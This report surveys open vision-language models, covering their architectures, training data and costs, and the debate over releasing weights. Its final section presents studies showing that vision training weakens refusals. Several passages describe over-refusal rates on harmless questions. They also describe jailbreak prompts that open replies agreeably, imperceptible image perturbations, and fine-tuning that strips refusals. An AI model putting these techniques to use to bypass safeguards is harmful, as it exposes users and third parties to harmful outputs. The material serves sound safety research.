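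The Q-Former needs much more training than a matrix. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes two stages, one with the frozen image encoder and one with the frozen language model. Liu and colleagues give the training data as 129 million image-text pairs, compared with 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5's connector. The Q-Former also has to fit everything in the picture into 32 vectors, which is a tight limit for a page of print. After the fourth change in the table, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA beat a 14-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former, on all three tests. Both took 224-pixel pictures, and LLaVA had used only some of InstructBLIP's datasets. But LLaVA's training also updated the language model, while InstructBLIP's left it frozen, so the connector can't account for the whole difference.

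Flamingo, and later Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, put the cross-attention inside the language model. New layers between the existing ones let each text position attend to the image vectors, with the query q computed from the text. The image therefore takes up no room in the language model's input, but the new layers are large. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* reports a comparison in which this design added 2.5 billion parameters, while feeding visual tokens to the language model added 740 million.

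That comparison comes from *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024). They joined SigLIP to the language model Mistral-7B in both ways and averaged the scores on four tests. With both networks frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and visual tokens 60.3. Visual tokens did better, by 69.5 to 67.3, when they adapted the networks with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the existing weights fixed. When they tried to train every weight directly in the visual-token design, training became unstable and failed.

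The better design depends on whether the developer is willing to retrain the language model. A developer who wants to keep its answers to text-only questions exactly as they were can freeze it and use cross-attention. LLaVA's developers retrained theirs, and in that case the simple connector works almost as well as cross-attention.

Laurençon and colleagues also found that compressing 729 visual tokens to 64 raised the average score from 51.8 to 60.3, and that using more than 64 brought no gain. They acknowledge that other teams found the opposite. Later models compress less. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 cuts the number of visual tokens to a quarter by joining the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passing them through a two-layer connector. This method comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The first Qwen-VL used a more elaborate connector with its own queries, so Alibaba's developers also moved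 towards LLaVA's design.

### A middle stage with 85 million captions

LLaVA-OneVision (2024) added a stage between connector training and instruction tuning. According to *LaCo* (2025), which reuses this training plan, the first stage trains only the connector and the other two train every parameter. The middle stage is meant to teach new knowledge from carefully selected data. Instruction tuning then starts with single images and moves on to a mixture that includes multi-image and video examples. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports 3.2 million examples for the first of these two steps and 1.6 million for the second.

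LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 enlarged the middle stage to 85 million captioned images, 65 million with English captions and 20 million with Chinese. LLaVA's developers had balanced their data by counting noun phrases in captions, but many of the new images came with poor captions or none. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 team instead used an existing CLIP-style model to match each image to the closest few of 500,000 concepts. To cover rare subjects as well as common ones, they gave images with rarer concepts a higher chance of being selected. If a thousand times as many images match "dog" as match "sundial", each sundial image gets about a thousand times the weight of each dog image.

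Another model then wrote the captions from the images themselves, whereas GPT-4 had written its descriptions without seeing them. Any mistakes the captioning model makes still become training answers. The instruction stage used 22 million examples, covering areas such as charts, documents, counting and mathematics, together with a public collection called FineVision.

Training the encoder as well seems to have helped. The developers took the encoder from a finished LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 model and compared it with the original encoder, using the same new language model and data for both. The retrained encoder scored 64.8 on text and document tests, compared with 61.1 for the original, and 73.4 on general tests, compared with 70.8. It had also processed many more images, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of unfreezing it from that of the extra data.

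The model with 8 billion parameters beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 tests, and the one with 4 billion beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all 27. The larger model's lead was narrow, averaging 74.2 against 72.2 on general questions and 41.1 against 40.8 on reasoning, and it lost 25.2 to 32.8 on a test that puts the question inside the picture. It was also built on a newer language model, Qwen3 rather than Qwen2.5. Laurençon and colleagues had found that a better language model alone added 5.1 points to their average, more than the 3.3 from a better encoder. The results therefore show that public data can produce a model as good as Qwen2.5-VL, but not that the data are better than Alibaba's.

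### Using compressed video to choose patches

Video models usually sample frames at regular intervals, which wastes visual tokens on scenes where nothing happens and can miss quick movements. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses video compression to decide what to keep. Formats such as H.264 store a complete frame only occasionally, and for the frames in between they store how parts of the picture moved and what corrections are needed. The number of bytes used for these in-between frames therefore shows roughly how much is changing.

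The method first divides the video into groups of frames. It adds up the bytes stored for changes and closes a group when the sum reaches a quota:

quota = total bytes stored for changes / number of groups wanted

It then shifts the boundary to a quieter moment nearby. Busy passages fill the quota quickly, so their groups are short. In one example, 448 frames fall into 13 groups, with a quota of about 211,000 bytes. Each group keeps one complete frame and, from the other frames, only the blocks of four patches with the most movement or the largest corrections. Each patch keeps its original time and position. A diagram on the project's web page, LMMs-Lab's *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), shows 54 visual tokens covering 18 frames this way, compared with six under regular sampling.

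The connector is still a two-layer network, and the language model is Qwen3-8B with no additions for video. Training starts from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and adds about 8 million video captions and 4 million spatial questions. Only the last of the four stages uses the compressed format, for videos of 10 to 15 minutes.

On the same model, switching from regularly sampled frames to the compressed format raised the average score from 35.5 to 45.2 on three tests of finding when an event happens in a video. The advantage shrank as the frame limit rose, and regular sampling remained better for small, still details.

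LLaVA-OneVision-2 averaged 62.5 on 18 video tests, against 58.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. One of the 18 is JumpScore, which LLaVA-OneVision-2's developers created. It asks for the start time of every jump in 189 skipping-rope videos, and LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 74.9 against Qwen3-VL-8B's 30.1. Without JumpScore, the average lead falls from 4.3 points to 1.9. On images and documents, LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 79.7, slightly behind both Qwen3-VL-8B (80.7) and its own predecessor (80.0).

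### Pointing and outlining in Molmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Molmo 3 in December 2026, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model is built to work out where things are in space. Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes two stages of training. The first covers basic image skills, and the second adds video and sets of images and uses 22.32 million different examples. 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a Chinese press report, puts the first stage at about 12.9 million samples and reports that the model was built from Qwen3 and SigLIP 2.

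LLaVA-1.5 learned to give an object's position by writing coordinates as text. Molmo 3 instead produces a special token that selects a place among the image features, and Ai2 found that returning to written coordinates made the model worse. Another special token lets it outline a whole object. The model also estimates how likely it is that the object is in the image, and the user can set how high that estimate must be before the model points. Such a check could help a VLM that describes objects that aren't there, but this one applies to pointing and outlining, not to free descriptions.

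Earlier practice was to have GPT-4 guess at a scene, but Ai2 bases some of its training data on calculation and human annotation. For one set of spatial questions, a program calculates the answers from a three-dimensional model of the scene, and a language model only words the questions. For another set, 552 people marked where to hold an object and which way to move it. A model trained on their marks scored 74.0 for the direction of movement, compared with 50.5 for one trained on marks from another model.

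The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 3 beat OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra in 11 of the 13 categories that Ai2 compared. It also beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon at judging distances and which way surfaces face. But Ai2 chose the categories, wrote 11 new tests for them and built training data for the same skills. The result therefore shows what a small specialised model can do, but doesn't show that Molmo 3 is the better general assistant. At outlining objects, Molmo 3 scored 84.0, against 92.2 for SAM 3, a model built mainly for that task.

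### What the training costs

| | Captioned images | Instruction examples | Hardware and time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 595,000 | 158,000 | 8 A100s, up to 14 hours | up to 112 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 558,000 | 665,000 | 8 A100s, about 26 hours | about 208 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8 billion), middle stage only | 85 million | none | 128 A800s, 3.7 days | about 11,400 |

The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The middle stage alone took about 55 times as many processor-hours as all of LLaVA-1.5's training.

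The developers say that training LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 fits within a compute budget of $16,000, but they don't break the figure down. If the middle stage used the whole budget, processor time would cost $1.41 an hour. The budget must also cover the instruction stage, which also trains every parameter on tens of millions of examples, so $16,000 is enough only if the developers paid less than $1.41 an hour. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of the compute cost of the final training run. It doesn't cover staff or failed experiments, and the developers got their language model free. At $1.41 an hour, training LLaVA-1.5 would have cost about $300.

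Liu and colleagues found that training LLaVA-1.5 on a random half of its instruction data preserved more than 98% of its performance. The models also run on modest hardware. According to 智东西, the smaller version of Molmo 3 needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger version needs 24, with more required for long videos.

### Which parts an outsider can rebuild

Anyone can download a Qwen-VL model, but nobody outside Alibaba can repeat its training. The first version was trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs and 50 million instruction examples, and both sets included private data. The LLaVA models come with their data and code. Ai2 promises to release both for Molmo 3, but the training code was not yet online on 4 December 2026.

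The two groups now differ little in test scores, and the main practical difference is which experiments they allow. Yu and colleagues could test whether errors in the instruction data cause hallucination because they could clean the data and train again. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 while training only selected parts. The study used these models because their data and training procedure are public. A researcher using Qwen-VL can train the finished model further but can't find out how it would have turned out with different data.

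Even the fully open families usually build on a language model that isn't fully open. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision-2 and Molmo 3 all start from Qwen3, whose training text Alibaba has not published. A bias or hidden behaviour that came from that text would be as hard to trace in Molmo 3 as in Qwen3. Ai2 offered an alternative with Molmo 2-O, a version of the previous Molmo model built on Ai2's own language model, Olmo. Ai2 describes every component of Molmo 2-O as open.

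### Models that learn from images earlier

All these models add vision to a language model that has already learned from text. InternVL3, an open-weight model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also starts from one, but then learns from images and text together in a single stage of pre-training. It still has an encoder and a connector, so it differs from LLaVA more in its training stages than in its parts. Laurençon and colleagues mention a more radical option, in which images and text share one set of parameters that starts from random numbers. A developer who chooses this option gives up the savings of starting from two existing networks.

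## The main positions on releasing the weights

Developers of vision-language models disagree about what to publish. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models without the training data, Ai2 releases the data as well, and OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed models. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies replied with an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed it by 3 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend, but Anthropic did not sign.

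Supporters of open release think developers should be free to publish weights unless there is good evidence that a release would do harm. Supporters of staged release want developers to widen access step by step, as evidence of safety comes in. Others want developers to withhold the weights of any model above some level of danger.

These people disagree less about today's small models than the dispute suggests. The letter's signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" in open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. They disagree mostly about more capable models and about who has to produce the evidence.

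### The case for open release

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust in an AI system should come from independent researchers examining the evidence, not from the developer's assurances. In one of its examples, Arb Research and several universities studied Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open language model. They used its training data and copies of the model saved during training to show that paraphrased test questions can make progress look greater than it is. They could not have done this with the weights alone, so the example supports fully open release more than it supports open weights.

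Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also distinguish what weights make possible from what requires data. They consider weights essential for several kinds of research on security and on how models work internally. They point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A downloaded model stays the same as long as someone keeps the file.

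Privacy is a more practical reason to want the weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' data to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about sensitive data in general, but it is probably stronger for pictures, because they are harder to anonymize than text. A photograph may identify someone by a face, a tattoo or the view from a window, and blurring these may remove what the model was supposed to examine.

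The argument about power is that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this control to the influence of social media platforms, and argue that open weights let more people make that decision. The letter's signatories add that customers with open weights can change suppliers, and that competition lowers prices. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, which few organisations can afford, and they expect open weights to do little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

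Kapoor and colleagues also hope that customised open models will vary more in their behaviour, so that one flaw does not affect every product at once. Recent VLMs give some reason to doubt this. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision-2 and Molmo 3 come from two groups of developers, but all three start from Qwen3 and could inherit the same flaw from it.

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams examining a model will find more weaknesses than its developer would alone. They add that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because thieves can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

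The US government came close to this position in 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out. After 332 public comments, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and leave developers free to release their models for now. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The study left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which would exclude both versions of Molmo 3, although NTIA warned that size is a poor guide to ability, especially for models that handle more than text.

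The case for open release depends on these premises:

1. People who have the weights can find flaws and check safety claims that they could not find or check through a closed service.
2. Science needs models that outsiders can keep, alter and test again, often together with the training data.
3. Running a model locally keeps private images private.
4. Without open weights, a few companies would decide what AI may do and who may use it.
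5. A release adds little harm to what existing tools already allow, and helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The fifth premise is about marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

The difficulty lies in deciding what the world without the release contains. Take again the man who wants to work out his former partner's address from a photograph, and suppose that 1,000 people attempt the same thing. With maps and search engines, 50 of them succeed. Closed models raise the number to 60, and the VLMs that anyone can already download raise it to 80. A developer then publishes a better VLM, and 83 succeed. (All these figures are invented.)

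| Tools in the world without the release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Marginal risk of the new VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and search engines | 50 | 33 |
| Maps, search engines and closed models | 60 | 23 |
| All of these and the VLMs already released | 80 | 3 |

NTIA considered all three comparisons. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it more than both closed models and other technologies did. When considering whether to restrict a future model, it also considered how much risk the model would add to that from weights already available. By that standard, the new VLM's marginal risk is 3 per 1,000, because withholding it would prevent only three successes. The other 30 would still occur through closed models and earlier releases.

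Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add harm, asks how easily people could defend themselves against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies had therefore not established a marginal risk, but this does not show that the risk is small.

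Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and came to opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for the use of AI to find weaknesses in software. Attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. This problem was also old, and a single program on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open image generators made it much worse, because people could fine-tune them on one particular person and share the result with others who had no technical skill. Many of the generators also ran on an ordinary laptop.

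Neither verdict applies to today's VLMs. The verdict on software was based on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If open models reach that level, the risk will need a new estimate. The verdict on sexual imagery is about models that produce pictures, while VLMs produce text.

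The main objection to marginal risk is that small increments can add up. If the new VLM and the nine after it each add three successes per 1,000, the total rises from 80 to 110, more than twice what maps and search engines allowed. Yet each of the ten developers can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this danger to the choice of baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, while a pre-AI baseline stops at an earlier date, such as 2023. The tenth developer would have to report 60 if the baseline were maps and search engines. The paper found that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

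OpenAI applied the post-AI baseline before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this standard a moving target, because every release changes the set of models that the next developer compares its own with.

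GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that some harms grow with the number of users. A model that gives bad health advice harms additional people even when a rival's model gives the same advice. Companies that measure themselves against each other may also lower their standards so gradually that nobody notices.

Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk altogether. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* describes a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would excuse it. It would not, and marginal risk gives the same answer. The second laboratory raises the monthly chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is nearly as large as its total risk. Models are different where an attacker needs only one that works, because an attacker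 who already has a suitable VLM gains little from a second that is equally good.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know what one release will change should compare it with the existing models. A government writing a rule for all developers should consider the whole series of releases, because its rule could prevent all ten. NTIA used the narrower comparison but warned against a common misuse of it, noting that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

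### Widening access in stages

NTIA also noticed a drawback to waiting for evidence of harm. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that could justify restricting a model may come only after its release. Supporters of staged release want to collect that evidence earlier, while the developer can still stop the release.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, proposes giving people access to a model in several ways before anyone can download it:

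| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Send queries | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model on the provider's computers | Build tools that detect and block misuse |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine weights and internal values | Learn how the model fails and what it could do without its refusals |
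| The public | Send queries under monitoring | Show how people misuse the model before the controls come off |

At each step, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. This may eventually lead to publishing the weights, but not automatically. It published the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small after tests found that they did not materially add to the risk from existing open-weight models.

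The precedent for early access is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. Security researchers follow a similar custom when they privately tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to fix it. Hosted fine-tuning is meant to keep most of the benefits of openness, since customers can train the model on their own data while the provider watches for misuse and can cut them off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this stage because it runs Tinker, a service of this kind.

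*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes basing access to models on how dangerous they are. Most would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a closed environment, without obtaining the weights. If no arrangement made a model safe enough, its developer would not release it.

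The two proposals differ most over who decides. Thinking Machines describes how a company could make its own choices, and admits it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes and outside experts to develop common thresholds. As an example of what happens without them, they note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had meanwhile published an updated version of its model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. This shows how little one company's caution restrains another, but not that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4. Özcan and colleagues concede that the index doesn't measure the risk that worried Anthropic.

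Both proposals involve giving some outsiders the weights or close access to them, and weights shared with selected outsiders have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, the language model that LLaVA was later built from, with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. Sandboxes and hosted fine-tuning reduce this risk because the weights stay with the provider, but researchers then depend on the provider for access.

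Misuse observed under monitored access is also an uncertain guide to misuse after release. People who know that a company is watching may behave well or wait until they can download the weights. The most careful attackers would be the hardest to detect, so a trial period with little detected misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Thinking Machines tries to compensate by fine-tuning models to remove their refusals and testing the resulting models, which doesn't depend on catching attackers.

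Staged release is also hard to time. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, but NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Technical methods may eventually help. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper describes split deployment, in which a developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server. He lists the security and efficiency of such methods among the field's open problems.

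Staged release needs three premises of its own:

6. What people do with limited access shows how they would misuse the weights.
7. Defenders can use a head start to repair weaknesses before attackers have the model.
8. Hosted fine-tuning and supervised research access preserve most of the benefits of a download.

### Withholding weights above some level of danger

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the fullest early case for withholding weights. They agreed that publishing software and AI models had done far more good than harm until then. They worried about future models that match or exceed people at a broad range of mental tasks, and about extreme harms such as biological weapons or attacks on power grids. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level, but recommended preparing for the possibility that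 the next generation would. They concluded that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least not initially".

Their first reason is that nobody can undo a release. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one have no reason to switch.

The second is that attackers can remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues note that anyone could disable the filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Removing refusals from the model itself takes fine-tuning, which requires some data and skill but much less than training a new model. Attackers could also use fine-tuning to add dangerous abilities, although Seger and colleagues expect this to be harder. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many developers of open models include few safeguards.

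Seger and colleagues also dispute the comparison with open-source software, which the signatories of the 2026 letter rely on. When a programmer finds a bug in published software, someone can usually correct the faulty lines and release the fix. A flaw in a model may involve billions of weights, with no faulty line to correct. Researchers need more time and money to find such flaws, the known fixes are often unreliable, and people who have built products on the model may never install them. Meanwhile, attackers can study the same weights. Seger and colleagues therefore expect publishing increasingly capable models to help attackers more than defenders, the reverse of what they see in ordinary software.

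Amodei makes a similar argument about biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. The example is more persuasive than a general claim about attackers and defenders because it gives a reason for the imbalance. Nobody can manufacture and administer billions of doses in the hours it takes a software company to distribute a repair. Because this reason depends on how long vaccines take, the example doesn't show that attackers would have the advantage in other fields.

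Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and wants the results to determine whether open models pose a greater risk. It does not ask for a ban on open weights. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work. Anthropic thus shares this position's premises about danger and irreversibility, but does not say how many models would fail the tests.

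Some of the latest warnings concern release of any kind, including through a closed service. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were too dangerous for the public. If they are right, keeping the weights private would not be enough, since a closed service could also do serious harm.

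Critics attribute this position to self-interest. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet and that would eliminate smaller companies and open models. Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. Companies also have commercial reasons for openness. For example, Özcan and colleagues mention that a developer may give a model away to increase demand for its other products. These motives are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

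A harder problem for this position is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another soon publishes an equally capable model. Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to publish later, once society is better prepared and safeguards have improved. That requires a delay long enough for the preparation to happen. The case for withholding therefore needs four premises:

9. Nobody can recall published weights.
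10. Attackers can remove the safeguards that developers build into a model.
11. Above some level of ability, a release helps attackers more than defenders.
12. Withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities long enough for defences to improve.

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled, and the letter's signatories acknowledge it. The premise about attackers and defenders contradicts the fifth premise, that defenders gain at least as much as attackers, only for models above the threshold. Someone could therefore consistently support the open release of Molmo 3 and oppose the release of a model that can design viruses.

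### What changes when a model can see

Most of these arguments apply equally to text-only models. Any model's weights can be fine-tuned and cannot be recalled once released, and a few companies could dominate AI with or without vision. Vision also adds less marginal risk than one might expect. Anyone can already download Qwen3, so the marginal risk of a VLM built from it comes only from what the encoder, the connector and the additional training add, not from Qwen3's existing ability to write persuasive lies or computer code.

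Attackers can also manipulate the model through its image input. A picture consists of many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly without making the picture look odd, which is rarely possible with the words of a sentence. This matters most for the malicious third party, whose message has to look harmless.

A VLM may also recognise people and places, even if its developer never planned this, as LLaVA did with Elon Musk. Seger and colleagues include the surveillance of whole populations among the uses they fear. A government could run an open VLM on its own computers to search millions of camera images for people at a protest. No provider would see the requests, just as none sees a hospital's scans when the hospital runs the model itself. These harms don't depend on a model matching human experts across many fields, so a threshold designed for biological weapons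 could miss them. Removing recognition would have a drawback too, since people with poor sight use similar models to find out what is in front of them.

A VLM that controls a browser or a robot can act on its mistakes. In March 2026, Ai2 released MolmoWeb, an open system that operates a web browser from screenshots alone. Ai2 has also built a robot-control system around the smaller version of Molmo 3. It reports that this system matches those built on Qwen models of similar size in standard object-handling tests and does better on tasks with greater spatial demands. If an altered picture misleads a VLM that only describes images, the user gets a wrong description, but a misled VLM that controls a browser may send a message or buy something before anyone notices. A factory can test an open model for this weakness on its own machines, and an attacker can run the same tests.

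Vision may also make a dangerous model more useful. NTIA reports that some experts worry that models which handle more than text would be better laboratory assistants. Written instructions often leave out what an experienced scientist notices at a glance, such as the colour of a failed culture, and a model that can examine a photograph might supply it. NTIA found in 2024 that no existing model gave more help with such weapons than the internet did, but that finding may not hold for current models. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines considered whether the model's ability to handle several kinds of input would make harmful abilities easier to use.

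### The factual questions

Part of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can determine how much privacy or competition is worth a given risk of harm, or whether a company, a government or each user should decide what a model may do. But the positions also depend on facts that researchers can investigate:

- Does adding vision weaken a language model's safety training? If it does, a VLM may be more dangerous than the language model inside it, even when that language model is already public.
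- How much easier is it to attack a model through images when its weights are public? The answer affects whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release (premises 5 and 11).
- Do attacks built on open models work on closed ones? If they do, publishing one model endangers people who use another, and keeping weights private gives less protection than it seems to.
- Can safeguards last once the weights are public? Premise 10 is that they cannot. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would remove one of the main reasons for withholding a model.
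- What can outsiders learn from open weights that a closed service does not show? Supporters of open release expect a great deal (premises 1 and 2), while supporters of staged release think supervised access could provide most of it (premise 8).
- Does restricting one model keep its abilities out of reach, and for how long? Withholding weights makes sense only if the delay is useful (premise 12), and a head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before someone else publishes a similar model (premise 7).

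## Does adding vision weaken a language model's safety training?

Anyone who downloads a language model can attach an image encoder to it, and training LLaVA-1.5 would have cost only about $300 at the rate estimated earlier. The language model's developer may have spent months teaching it to refuse harmful requests, but can't control how the extra training affects those refusals. If the refusals survive, safety tests of the language model are also informative about the VLMs built from it. If they don't, every new VLM needs its own safety training. This matters less to a determined malicious user, who can retrain a downloaded model anyway, than to a school that installs a VLM for its pupils and assumes it will refuse whatever the original model refused.

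### The same requests before and after training

The simplest test is to send the same text-only requests to a language model and to the VLM built from it. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) did this with three pairs of models, using 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and 450 questions from XSTest. Of the XSTest questions, 200 are harmful and 250 only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The researchers counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on their list.

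| Share of requests answered (%) | AdvBench, harmful | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, flagged examples removed | 5.8 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, flagged examples removed | 1.7 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
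| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Every VLM answered more harmful requests than the language model it was built from. Vicuna-7B answered 19 of XSTest's 200 harmful questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 53. Llama 2 Chat refused every AdvBench request, while MiniGPT-v2, which was built from it, answered nearly a fifth. But Vicuna's refusals were already easy to bypass before vision was added. When Zong and colleagues added an instruction to open the reply with an agreeable phrase, Vicuna-7B answered 69% of the AdvBench requests and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 78%.

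Harmful examples in the training data were one possible cause. Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5's data through Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, and it flagged 247 examples, about one in 2,700, including sexual material, insults to religious groups and jailbreak prompts. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 45 of the 200 harmful questions, so cleaning the data undid about a quarter of the increase in harmful answers. Cleaning undid most of the increase in the larger model, but that increase was only nine questions. The classifier had probably missed some harmful examples, so the experiment couldn't establish whether perfectly clean data would have prevented the loss of safety.

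The last column of the table shows that the VLMs also refused fewer harmless questions. Vicuna-7B answered harmless questions 64.5 percentage points more often than harmful ones, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B the difference was 64.7 points. LLaVA therefore separated the two kinds of question about as well as Vicuna did, but answered both more often. Its training data would encourage this. GPT-4 was instructed to write only questions it could answer with confidence, so the examples rarely show an assistant declining.

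Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered LLaVA's data more strictly, dropping every example whose text or image a classifier flagged, and trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on the rest. Its attack success rate on written requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of these requests came from WildJailbreak, which draws on jailbreaks people have used in practice. On SorryBench, the other text test, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model's other language abilities barely changed. Harmful examples may make the loss of safety worse, as Zong and colleagues found, but it evidently happens without them too.

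In the same experiment, the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. Zong and colleagues had found that Llama 2 Chat refused only 31.6% of these questions. The two teams probably used different system prompts or lists of refusal phrases, so refusal rates are best compared within a single study.

In a third study, *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,800 answers by hand rather than relying on automatic refusal counts, which are crude. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2, along with the language model behind each, on 40 questions about forbidden subjects. They asked each question on its own and after each of four jailbreak prompts. All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their language models. LLaVA's reported rate of harmful answers was 27.5 percentage points higher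 than that of its language model, Vicuna, with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points higher without them. But the VLMs received a picture with every question, so these figures combine the effect of the extra training with the effect of the picture.

### Forgetting, and where in the model it happens

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the VLMs forget how to refuse, just as a network can lose any skill that further training doesn't reinforce. This explanation fits the results on written requests, where an image can't be the cause.

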